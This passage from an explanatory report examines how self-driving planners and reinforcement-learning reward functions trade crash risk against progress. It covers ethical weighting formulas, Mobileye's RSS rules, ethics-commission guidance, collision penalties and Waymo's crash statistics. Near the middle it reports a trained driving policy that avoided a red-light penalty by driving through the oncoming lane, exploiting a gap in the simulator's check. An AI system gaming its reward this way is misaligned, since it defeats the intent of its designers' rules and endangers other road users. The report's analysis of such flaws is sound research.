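Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to crash records from the US road safety agency. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, which here was whether a person suffered a serious injury or worse. The value of *c*<sub>area</sub> depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. They fitted one curve for people inside vehicles and another for vulnerable road users, meaning pedestrians, cyclists and others without a vehicle body around them.

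A path covers several moments, each with its own risk. Adding these risks up would count the same possible collision repeatedly, so the planner keeps only the highest value for each person. The drawback is that a path that keeps a cyclist in moderate danger for five seconds scores no worse than one that does so for half a second.

### Choosing a path

The planner first checks each possible path against a limit that the team calls the maximum acceptable risk. If any paths fall within the limit, it must choose one of them, weighing risk against comfort and progress. If overtaking the cyclist would exceed the limit and waiting would not, the car waits, however much time overtaking would save. If every path exceeds the limit, the planner compares them on risk alone.

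The cost of risk combines four principles:

Risk cost = *a* × total risk + *b* × equality + *c* × worst-off − *a* × responsibility

The letters *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that someone has to choose. (The preprint mistakenly repeats the total-risk term at the end of this formula, but its text makes clear that the last term is responsibility.)

| Principle | Formula for *n* road users | Effect on the choice of path |
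|---|---|---|
| Total risk | (*R*₁ + … + *R*ₙ)/*n* | favours less risk on average |
| Equality | average gap between two people's risks, over all pairs | favours similar risks |
| Worst-off | (largest *H*)<sup>*γ*</sup>, with *γ* at least 1 | favours a milder worst crash |
| Responsibility | *r*₁*R*₁ + … + *r*ₙ*R*ₙ, with each *r* from 0 to just below 1 | gives less weight to people who cause the danger |

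An example with invented risks, far higher than those in ordinary traffic, shows how the principles can favor different paths. The car can pass close to the cyclist on path 1 or use more of the other lane on path 2. For simplicity, the example assumes that nobody bears special responsibility, the worst possible crash is equally severe on both paths, and comfort and progress are the same.

| | Path 1 | Path 2 |
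|---|---|---|
| Risk to the car's passenger | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Risk to the oncoming car | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Total-risk term (average) | 0.0040 | 0.0043 |
| Equality term (average gap) | 0.0053 | 0.0007 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.0093 | 0.0050 |

A car that minimised total risk would take path 1. If total risk and equality have equal weight, path 2 scores far better. Compared with path 1, path 2 quadruples the passenger's risk, doubles the oncoming driver's and slightly raises the total, but it cuts the cyclist's risk by almost half. An engineer would have to give total risk more than 14 times the weight of equality for path 1 to score better.

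The equality term can also favor a path that makes nobody safer. If all three people faced a risk of 0.009 on a third path, the cyclist would be no safer than on path 1 and the other two would be in much more danger. But the gaps between them would vanish, so the cost would be 0.0090 and the planner would rank this path above path 1. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The ceiling on risk would not rule out this path without also ruling out path 1, since the highest individual risk is the same on both.

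Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) also criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports their objections that the team had taken some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. As the example shows, a weighted sum can handle conflicting principles, but only because somebody has decided how much each one counts.

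The worst-off term makes that decision harder because it ignores how likely a crash is. Geisslinger and colleagues based the term on John Rawls's theory of justice, which gives priority to the people who are worst off. With *γ* set to 1, a conceivable crash with a harm of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the cost, while the average risk on path 1 adds 0.0040. With *γ* set to 4, the same crash adds about 0.008. The exponent therefore acts as a further weight, and setting *a*, *b* and *c* equal does not give the principles equal influence.

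### When someone else causes the danger

Pedestrians who know that a self-driving car will always stop may start walking out in front of it. The responsibility term is partly meant to discourage this by giving less weight to the risk to people who create it. Moral Machine visitors also favoured pedestrians who crossed legally, but they were choosing who would die, while the planner only gives a risk less weight.

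The planner judges whether someone has broken the rules by computing the area they could reach within the limits of physics and traffic law. If a collision would happen outside that area, the planner assigns them some responsibility. It also assigns drivers a small share at all times, because heavy, fast vehicles create most of the danger on the road, and a larger share to a driver who runs into the car ahead, because they had room to avoid it. The team admits that software cannot judge responsibility fully. For example, it can't distinguish a person who runs into the road to escape an attacker from one who isn't paying attention.

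Two terms in the preprint's formula can also combine to reward the car for putting a responsible person in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues gave responsibility the same weight as total risk so that the car would never try to endanger such a person without any benefit, but the total-risk term is an average and the responsibility term is a sum. With three road users, the average includes one-third of each person's risk. If one of them has a responsibility of 0.5, the formula adds one-third of that person's risk and subtracts half of it, so the combined value of the two terms falls as the person's risk rises. Averaging the responsibility term as well would solve this.

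### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner, with its principles weighted equally, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Some scenarios came from recordings of real traffic, and engineers had designed others to be dangerous. The scenarios included city streets, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. The team compared the ethical planner with a "selfish" planner that minimised only its own car's risk and a "standard" planner that ignored risk.

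Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the team compared the 100 highest for each group of people. Both planners that accounted for risk lowered these risks for every group compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but it exposed other people, especially vulnerable road users, to considerably less. The team describes this as moving risk from vulnerable road users to the car, with the risk to those users falling by more than the risk to the car rises. Vulnerable road users still faced more risk than the people in the car because a collision hurts them more.

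We would expect a planner that counts other people's risk to lower it, at least when the same risk model is used to measure the result. The simulated crashes are a more independent test, but they provide weaker evidence. They broadly fit the pattern, except that the ethical and selfish planners did similar amounts of harm to other road users as a whole. The team attributes this discrepancy to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

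In these simulations, other road users follow fixed routes and never react to the car, so the team left the responsibility term out of the test. On real roads, a driver might brake when the car pulls out, and a pedestrian might learn to exploit its caution. The risk estimates also accounted only for uncertainty about where others would go, so even the fairest formula for weighing risk would not protect a cyclist the car failed to detect.

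Geisslinger and colleagues did not recommend any values for the weights or for the ceiling on risk. They want a social consensus among road users to set these values, and they planned surveys as a next step. The planner is therefore a way to carry out a decision about fairness that society has yet to make.

### Risk as other road users see it

Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that a self-driving car's planner should estimate danger from the other driver's perspective as well as the car's own. A driver being overtaken by the car may feel quite safe, or she may not know it is there until it cuts in from her blind spot. The car's sensors detect her clearly in both cases, and its planner might rate the manoeuvre as safe.

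For each pairing of the car with another road user, they calculate one risk to the car and one to the other road user. The two risks can differ because each depends on how well that party can predict the other, and because the same crash would hurt one party more. An "egoistic" planner minimises the average of the car's own risks, an "altruistic" one minimises the average of everyone else's, and a "collective" one minimises the mean of those two averages. All three also try to keep to a set route and speed.

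The Munich planner's harm formula assigns more harm to the lighter and less protected party, but the planner does not estimate what the other road user can foresee. Tolksdorf and colleagues say that the planner accounts for neither kind of difference, which seems too harsh.

The researchers simulated 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 from recordings of an American highway. They ran the altruistic and collective planners at three levels of uncertainty, based on how poorly others could predict the car. In one merge, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict it well. When they could predict it less well, it slowed down and joined behind the next vehicle, where there was more room.

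Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the risk to its own car by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Combined risk was equal or lower. The passenger lost very little time, at least at the T-junctions, where the car travelled an average of about 52 metres per scenario with either planner.

The purely altruistic planner, which left the passenger out, did worse than the collective planner, which counted everyone, including the passenger. It put the car in much more danger without consistently making other people safer than the collective one did. At the T-junctions with the highest uncertainty, the altruistic car also covered only about 46 metres on average.

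These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. Other vehicles did not react here either, and the researchers set by hand how predictable the car appeared to those vehicles, because models for estimating this are at an early stage. Their severity calculation also changed little between the two points of view. The study is therefore mainly about what drivers can foresee, and less about a cyclist's greater fragility. Tolksdorf and colleagues expect a better severity model to show larger differences between the two sides.

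### Safe distances in place of weights

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written for the driving-technology company Mobileye, presents a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS gives the car duties to other road users instead of adding up people's risks. It is a mathematical version of the "duty of care" in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their acts could harm others.

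Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had a practical reason to prefer rules to safety statistics. Human drivers have roughly one fatal accident per million hours, and the researchers assume that the public will want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing that a car is this safe by driving it would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to repeat the test after every change to the planning software.

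Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) has five basic rules. A car must not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way, and it must take care where it cannot see well. If it can avoid an accident without causing another, it must do so.

The first rule becomes a minimum gap. The worst reasonable case is that the vehicle ahead brakes hard just as the car behind is speeding up. The rear car then needs a distance of at least:

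*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

Here *v* is the rear car's speed, *u* is the front car's speed and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to *a*, and afterwards it brakes at *b* or harder. The front car brakes no harder than *B*. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last term is the distance the front car covers while braking to a stop.

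Suppose, for illustration, that both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the response time is half a second, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². The gap must then be at least about 23 metres. If it becomes any smaller, the rear car has half a second to react and must then brake until the gap is safe again.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that the required response is enough to prevent collisions. The car starts at a safe distance, and whenever the gap becomes too small, the response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for cars following one another, using a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof. If everyone obeyed the rules and the assumptions held, these cars would never collide. The proof covers only the car's decisions, so a car that fails to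 detect the vehicle ahead can still hit it.

Overtaking the cyclist requires a much longer gap. A car that uses the oncoming lane must leave enough room for both it and the oncoming vehicle to stop, and under RSS the car on the wrong side of the road must brake harder. If both travel at 50 km/h, with the same response time and acceleration, and the overtaking car brakes at 4 m/s² and the oncoming one at 3 m/s², they need about 79 metres between them. The overtaking car must also keep a safe distance from the cyclist beside it.

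None of these formulas includes a value for human harm, but the choice of numbers still involves a trade-off between safety and convenience. If the rear car allowed for the front car stopping instantly, the 23-metre gap would grow to about 35 metres. Setting *B* at 8 m/s² means accepting that the car may crash if someone brakes harder than that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that very cautious values would stop traffic from flowing normally, and want regulators to choose reasonable ones. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) explains that RSS requires cars to avoid aggressive driving but permits assertive driving, and that each society has to decide where assertive driving becomes aggressive.

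RSS also doesn't determine which permitted manoeuvre a car should choose. Mobileye's design leaves this to a function that scores each manoeuvre's long-term value. Engineers can train this function by reinforcement learning. A car could therefore obey every RSS rule and still pass each cyclist at the smallest permitted distance to save its passenger a few seconds. Engineers could combine the two approaches by using the Munich planner's formula to rank the manoeuvres that RSS allows.

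### What ethics bodies and the law allow

*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report by a German government commission, sets out twenty rules. They put human life above property and animals, and call for defensive driving that minimizes risk to vulnerable road users. They prohibit distinctions by age, sex or physical and mental condition, and say that a car must not "offset" victims against one another by sacrificing one person to save several.

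The commission allowed that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, which suggests that it did not mean to outlaw every planner that adds up risks. It compared such programming to compulsory vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but it lowers everyone's risk, and nobody knows beforehand who will be harmed. Similarly, a car's programming could be in the interest even of the people it later injures, provided that it reduces every road user's risk equally.

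The Munich planner does not clearly meet that condition. Path 2 protects the cyclist by raising the risk to the passenger and the oncoming driver. A defender could say that the condition applies to the programming as a whole, and that all three people may be safer than they would be among human drivers. Even then, their risks would probably not fall equally, since the planner is designed to give the largest benefit to whoever is in most danger.

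The commission also held that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved. A car following this rule could not drive onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian to save a group in the road, although most drivers in Faulhaber and colleagues' virtual-reality experiment did so. It added that the state may not require passengers to die for others. The commission could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and the car can save only some of them.

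An expert group that advised the European Commission in 2020 was more willing to redistribute risk. It considered how much harm each kind of road user suffers relative to their time on the road. If cyclists suffer a disproportionate share, regulators could require cars to slow down near them or give them more space, even if this leaves less vulnerable people worse off. The group saw this as correcting an existing inequality, not as valuing cyclists' lives more highly.

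It also said that no category of road user should be in more danger from automated cars than from conventional driving, and that helping cyclists must not push the total harm to another group above its current level. Path 2 is therefore acceptable if its extra risk leaves passengers and oncoming drivers, as groups, no worse off than they are today. This limit applies to outcomes over many journeys, so nobody could check it from a single overtaking manoeuvre.

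The European group saw dilemmas as an extreme case of this everyday management of risk. It did not prescribe whom a car should hit. If a car followed the ethical and legal principles throughout the events leading up to a crash, and no reasonable action could have prevented the dilemma, the group would accept the outcome by default.

Neither body could make law. The German government adopted an action plan in August 2017 to put its commission's rules into practice, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. The European Commission later set binding requirements in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles and is still in force, as amended. When a risk to life is unavoidable, a vehicle's software must not discriminate by personal characteristics, according to Comenius Blog's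 *Top priority*. That prohibits favoring the young, but it does not specify how much extra risk a passenger should accept to protect a cyclist.

### Whether companies' cars choose between victims

To avoid a crash, a car that follows Mobileye's RSS rules may brake or swerve only in ways that respect its duties to everyone else nearby. It may not swerve into a cyclist's path to spare a group of pedestrians, however large the group. If it has no permissible way to escape, it keeps braking as the rules require. Meder and colleagues found that people prefer a similar default, in which the car stays in its lane.

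A member of Daimler's board and Volkswagen's head of research and development took part in the German commission. They therefore helped write its ban on selecting victims by personal features, but we can't infer from this how either company programs its cars.

Another member of the commission, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, gave his university an interview headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies" (TUM, *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*). But Thomas Wagner, a traffic psychologist at the vehicle-testing company Dekra, says in All About Industries' *Safety and reliability must be ensured* that developers must determine how a fully automated car behaves in an unavoidable accident, including who might be harmed. Paulo and Kirchmair put that responsibility on the public in a 2025 book, according to Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*.

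Wagner's point applies even to a car with no rule for choosing victims. If engineers program it to brake in its lane, they have decided that the danger will usually fall on whoever is directly ahead, even though they have not chosen between a child and an older person. The speed and following distance they set also influence how hard the car will hit that person.

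## How much crash risk do trained driving objectives accept?

Engineers can train a driving policy instead of choosing a speed and following distance for every situation. The policy is a function that takes the car's observations as input and outputs an action, such as braking or steering. In reinforcement learning, the policy drives in a simulator, often in steps of a tenth of a second, and receives a reward at each step. The sum of the rewards over a trip is called its return. Over millions of trips, the training algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to better returns than expected.

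The sizes of the rewards determine how the policy trades safety against time. Knox and colleagues describe a 2018 reward function for crossing intersections in which the car loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 if it crashes and gains 1 when it gets across. Waiting one more second therefore lowers the total reward by 0.05, while crashing instead of getting across lowers it by 11. Waiting a second raises the expected reward only if it cuts the chance of a crash by more than about one in 220.

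### The indifference point

Knox and colleagues devised a test that shows how much crash risk a reward function accepts. It compares three trips. In the first, the car stays parked. In the second, it reaches its destination. In the third, it drives well until it crashes halfway. People would rank arriving first, staying parked second and crashing last. If the reward function ranks them the same way, there is some probability of success, *p*, at which setting out scores exactly as well as staying parked:

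*G*(idle) = *p* × *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crash)

Here *G* is the return of each trip, and *p* is the indifference point. A policy that succeeds less often than this would score better if it never left its parking space. At the indifference point, the car completes *p*/(1 − *p*) trips for every crash and drives another half-trip before the crash itself. This gives:

kilometres per collision = (*p*/(1 − *p*) + 0.5) × trip length

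Suppose a 10 km trip earns 1 for arriving, −10 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. Then 0 = *p* − 10(1 − *p*), so *p* is 10/11. The car completes ten trips for each crash, and the objective accepts one crash every 105 km. (The highest acceptable chance of a crash is 1/11, which is the chest-pain threshold, 1/(1 + *k*), with a cost ratio of 10.)

American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, according to figures quoted in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). For the objective in the example to accept only one crash per 800,000 km, the penalty would have to be about 80,000. The accepted crash rate also depends on trip length. With a penalty of 10 and trips of 1 km, the objective would accept a crash every 10.5 km.

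The indifference point is the crash rate above which the objective rates driving as worse than not driving at all. It does not predict how often a trained car will crash. Fewer crashes always raise the return in this example, so a policy that can avoid them without losing much time will do so.

### Nine reward functions from 2017 to 2020

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. Nine of the ten gave enough information for the test. Seven of those nine reward functions scored the trip that ends in a crash above staying parked, though one came from a racing video game. The table shows two of the seven, followed by the two that ranked the trips correctly.

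| Reward function | Parked | Crash halfway | Arrival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator, 2017 | 0 | 501 | 1,003 | crash scores above parking |
| Roundabout driving, 2019 | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 | crash scores above parking |
| Intersections, 2018 | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 | accepts a crash every 0.11 km |
| LeTS-Drive, 2019 | −120 | −2,342 | −31.4 | accepts a crash every 1.02 km |

(For LeTS-Drive's crash, the article prints −515.71, but the indifference point it reports, 0.9617, fits −2,342.)

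The CARLA reward function adds 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for total damage to the car, which equals the reward for moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. A crash still scores lower than arriving, mainly because the car loses the reward for the rest of the journey. But by the time it crashes, the car has gained about 500 points that it would not have gained by staying parked.

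LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, was the most cautious of the nine. Its penalty for a crash was 1,000 × (*v*² + 0.5), where *v* is the car's speed in metres per second, so the penalty rose steeply with speed.

For a human comparison, Knox and colleagues used the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of the same age. American society lets the first group drive but not the second, so its indifference point presumably lies between the two rates. All nine reward functions allowed a higher crash rate than the estimate for drunk teenagers. Even LeTS-Drive's allowed a rate 2,000 times as high.

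This comparison is rough because simulators count bumps that nobody would report to the police, and because Knox and colleagues had to assume the trip length for several systems. Neither problem is nearly large enough to account for a factor of 2,000.

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. A collision penalty chosen this way is a setting that helped training work, so it is weak evidence of how bad the researchers thought a crash would be. It may also produce quite different behaviour on roads where they never tried it.

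### Why not just raise the penalty?

Researchers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties low. Early in training, a policy might crash on half its trips. With a penalty of 80,000, its average return would be about −40,000, while parking would score 0. The policy would learn to stay parked, which is the right choice while it drives that badly, but it would then get no practice at driving.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they don't think it justifies a permanently low penalty. Engineers could start with a policy that already drives fairly well. They could also begin with a small penalty and raise it as the driving improves, until it reflects how much risk people will accept.

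To set the final value, Knox and colleagues propose pricing every outcome in money, as the expected gain or loss to everyone the trip affects. The terms would then share a unit, and engineers could add them without inventing weights. The value of a statistical life already supplies a price for small risks of death. Other outcomes are harder to price, such as breaking a traffic law or frightening a passenger by braking late. Engineers would also have to avoid counting the same damage twice, once as a collision and again as a repair bill.

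An invented example shows what such prices might imply. Suppose a 10 km trip is worth $20 to everyone involved, after costs. At the current official US value of $14.2 million, one death cancels out the benefit of 710,000 trips, so the objective accepts about one death per 7.1 million km. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, or one per 50 million km at 50 km/h, so the objective would accept driving about seven times as deadly as human driving. Counting injuries would narrow the gap, and the trained car might drive far more safely than its objective required, but money prices alone would not guarantee a car as safe as a human driver.

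### Penalties in newer systems

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found many of the same weaknesses. Many papers used the simplest safety term, a flat penalty that was the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some reward functions varied the penalty by what the car hit. One from 2018, which Knox and colleagues also examined, gave the same penalty of 100 for hitting a pedestrian as for hitting a vehicle, and 50 for hitting anything else, such as a tree. The penalty for driving on the pavement was also 100, even if nobody was there.

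Most papers in the review simply added the terms of the reward function together, and the reward functions consistently ignored economic costs. The reviewers found only one method for checking a reward function, a set of tests by Knox and colleagues. The reviewers also discuss ranking objectives by importance instead of weighting them. But if safety came strictly first, a car would never leave its parking space, because moving always adds some risk. One system that ranks objectives sets a threshold for each, and engineers must choose how much risk the threshold allows.

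Another survey, *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), lists reward terms that take effect before a crash, such as penalties for tailgating or for being seconds away from a collision. It also lists a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a car could presumably earn by staying parked.

The biggest change since then is the scale of training. In self-play, copies of one policy control all or most of the traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a policy this way on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, in under ten days on one eight-processor machine. Their reward function penalises collisions with vehicles and pedestrians, more heavily at high speed. They set the weight on collisions at random for each simulated driver and give it to the policy as an input, so a single network learns to drive both recklessly and cautiously. Engineers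 can select a cautious setting afterwards.

When every driver was set to put safety first, the simulated cars averaged over 3 million km between incidents. In a separate test on 44,097 scenarios from recorded traffic, the policy had 187 collisions, and the researchers judged that it had caused and could have avoided five of them. The cars in the first test shared the road only with copies of themselves, and neither test involved a physical car.

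Several later papers give exact collision penalties. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) subtracts 0.75 for a collision and lets the car continue to its goal, which earns 1. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) sets both the reward for arriving and the collision penalty at 1. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) trained drivers with a range of penalties, then selected a "careful-driver" setting with a collision penalty of 3 plus a tenth of the speed in metres per second. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses the same formula but replaces the 3 with a random number from 0 to 3.

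In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it in a real car. The policy earns a reward of 0.25 at each waypoint along its route. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) adds reinforcement learning to a policy that has first learned to imitate human drivers. Its reward is the car's rate of progress if the car avoids a collision and −1 if it collides.

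The table applies the test by Knox and colleagues to these rewards. The calculations assume that the car travels at 36 km/h, that it receives each penalty once, and that a crash ends the trip except in the first row. They omit small terms such as comfort and use the highest collision weight where the weight varies.

| Work | Reward for a full trip | Cost of a crash | Trip lengths per crash at the indifference point |
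|---|---|---|---|
| *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* | 1 | 0.75 | none, since crashing and then arriving beats parking |
| Sisask and colleagues | 2 (eight waypoints) | 2 | 1 |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| *CorrectionPlanner* | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Rowe and colleagues | 1 | 4 | 4.5 |

Rowe and colleagues' simulated trips also last only up to 20 seconds, so even the careful driver's objective would accept a crash for every 90 seconds of driving. By this measure, the newer penalties are about as lenient as the ones Knox and colleagues criticised. A project may also reuse an earlier project's penalties. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, took its collision and goal weights from work by Cornelisse and colleagues. All of these are research systems.

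The policies nevertheless drive far better than their objectives require. Under Cornelisse and colleagues' reward, one successful trip offsets one crash, but a policy trained on that reward alone caused a collision in only 2.1% of test scenarios. In most traffic, a skilled driver can avoid a crash and still complete the trip, so even a small penalty teaches a policy to avoid crashes. The size of the penalty matters more when safety takes time. The same policy drove very fast and went through narrow gaps. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute its haste to discounting, a standard practice in which later rewards count for less than earlier ones, so any delay makes a reward worth less. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also had to allow for discounting, so they kept red lights in their simulator to ten seconds or less to ensure that a driver with a high penalty for running one would never gain by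 doing so.

Sisask and colleagues' system shows two other ways a reward can fail to reflect what people care about. First, their policy receives no label distinguishing pedestrians from vehicles, because the perception software in their real car doesn't distinguish them. An object's size and speed provide clues, but the reward doesn't encourage more care around vulnerable road users. Second, the policy sometimes avoided the penalty for running a red light by driving through the oncoming lane, because the simulator penalised cars only for crossing a line on their own side of the road. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected.

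Some researchers now use language models to help shape the reward. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text. In one experiment, it removed the collision penalty and left only the reward shaped by the model. The system still had the fewest extreme collisions of the methods compared, although two other methods matched or beat it at navigation. Any weight it gave to a crash in that experiment came from the shaped reward, with no explicit number to check.

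### What recordings of human drivers can teach

Engineers can avoid choosing a collision penalty by training a network to imitate human drivers. In behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, the network learns from recordings of human driving to predict what the driver did next. Its objective includes no explicit penalty for collisions or other harm. If the recorded drivers leave a lot of room for cyclists, the network will tend to do so too, without any representation of why.

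Cloned policies are known to compound their mistakes. A small mistake puts the car in a position that human drivers rarely get into, where the network has few examples to follow, so it makes a larger mistake. Rowe and colleagues argue that collecting more recordings alone does not fix this.

Engineers use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer the drivers' reasons from their recorded driving. They usually begin with a list of things drivers might care about, such as time, comfort, distance from others and collisions. The method then searches for weights on these factors that make the recorded drives score better than the alternatives the drivers could have taken. The learned objective can then guide a car in situations that nobody recorded. Knox and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to check the weights, because nobody knows the true ones. They suggest testing learned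 objectives in the same way as handwritten ones.

The weight on a fatal crash is especially hard to learn. Cornelisse and colleagues report that the training recordings in Waymo's public motion dataset amount to about 52 days of driving, or roughly 1,250 hours. At one fatal accident per million hours, a sample of that size has about a one in 800 chance of containing one. If no recorded driver crashes, a penalty of 1,000 and a penalty of 100,000 can fit the recordings almost equally well. The learned penalty then depends largely on the limits that engineers put on the weights.

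Recordings of driving show many small choices, such as slowing down, but not how much drivers thought those choices reduced the risk. Suppose a driver loses two seconds by slowing down near a cyclist. If she believes this cuts the chance of killing him by one in a million, she is treating his death as at least as bad as losing two million seconds, or about 23 days. If she believes it cuts the chance by one in 100 million, the figure is more than six years. She may also have slowed down out of habit, or because the law required it.

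Companies train driving systems in simulation partly because dangerous situations are rare. According to PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the company trains its autonomous trucks by self-play because a person can drive for years without meeting a particular dangerous situation. A policy can learn what leads to crashes in a simulator, which can produce any number of them. Engineers still have to set the penalty for a crash, because the simulator doesn't determine how bad one is.

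Recordings of human driving can still make a policy safer. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies which maximise a reward may behave unpredictably around people, and uses a large model of human driving to keep them closer to human habits. Cornelisse and colleagues used much less human data. They trained a policy to imitate as little as 30 minutes of human driving, then ran self-play with an extra penalty for departing from what that policy would do.

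With between 30 minutes and three hours of recordings of people driving, the share of scenarios in which the car caused a collision fell from 2.1% to about 0.6% or 0.7%. The collisions also became milder, and the share that changed a vehicle's velocity by more than 15 mph, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The reward still subtracted 1 for every collision, however severe. The car kept larger gaps, gave way more often and took longer to finish its trips, an average of 64 steps instead of 38. It learned these habits from the recordings, which did not show how people weigh a death.

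Copying people more closely did not make the car safer still. Cornelisse and colleagues compared their policy with a leading imitation system trained on the full 52 days. That system resembled human driving more closely, scoring 0.755 against 0.725, but it caused collisions in 1.6% of scenarios. The other road users in these tests followed recorded paths and could not react, so the results may not carry over to real streets.

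## What have real crashes and near misses shown?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Other road users react to these cars, unlike the traffic in most simulations, and can be injured in collisions. The distance is long enough to compare the cars' rates of many kinds of crash with those of human drivers. But a crash rate does not show why a car hit somebody. The best evidence on that comes from official investigations of individual crashes and near misses.

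### Injuries per mile

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison and covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo's researchers, who did the study, reported that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 82% fewer that injured a cyclist than human drivers would have had over the same distance. In September 2026, Waymo updated the figures, using much the same method on almost five times the distance.

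| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | −82% |

(The first two rows are calculated from published rates and differences.)

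These counts include crashes that somebody else caused. Pedestrian injuries fell by more than injuries overall, the opposite of what we would expect if the cars put pedestrians at risk to protect their passengers. But we can't tell from these figures how much weight the cars give to pedestrians' safety, because better sensors, quicker reactions and never driving drunk would also reduce injuries.

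The human crash rate in this comparison is an estimate. According to Waymo, its researchers divide the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles such vehicles travel in the same areas, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the districts where the robotaxis drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. They also raise the injury figure, because Americans do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo must report all of its own to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator.

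Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. The researchers could not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

In *Rise of the machines*, a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' written accounts of 736 crashes involving highly automated cars. They excluded the 78% they judged too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the remaining crashes over about 50 million miles to the end of 2024. That was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

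The IIHS study could not confirm the figures for pedestrians and cyclists, because only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian and three involved a cyclist. Waymo's crash rate for cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times as high. The overall result also varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 3% more in Austin, where its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles.

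Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle have also fallen by 82%. Both comparisons rely on Waymo's own mileage and crash reports. Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. Across 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quotes, thinks the consistency across cities strengthens the conclusion. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the president of IIHS accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

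### Too few miles to compare deaths

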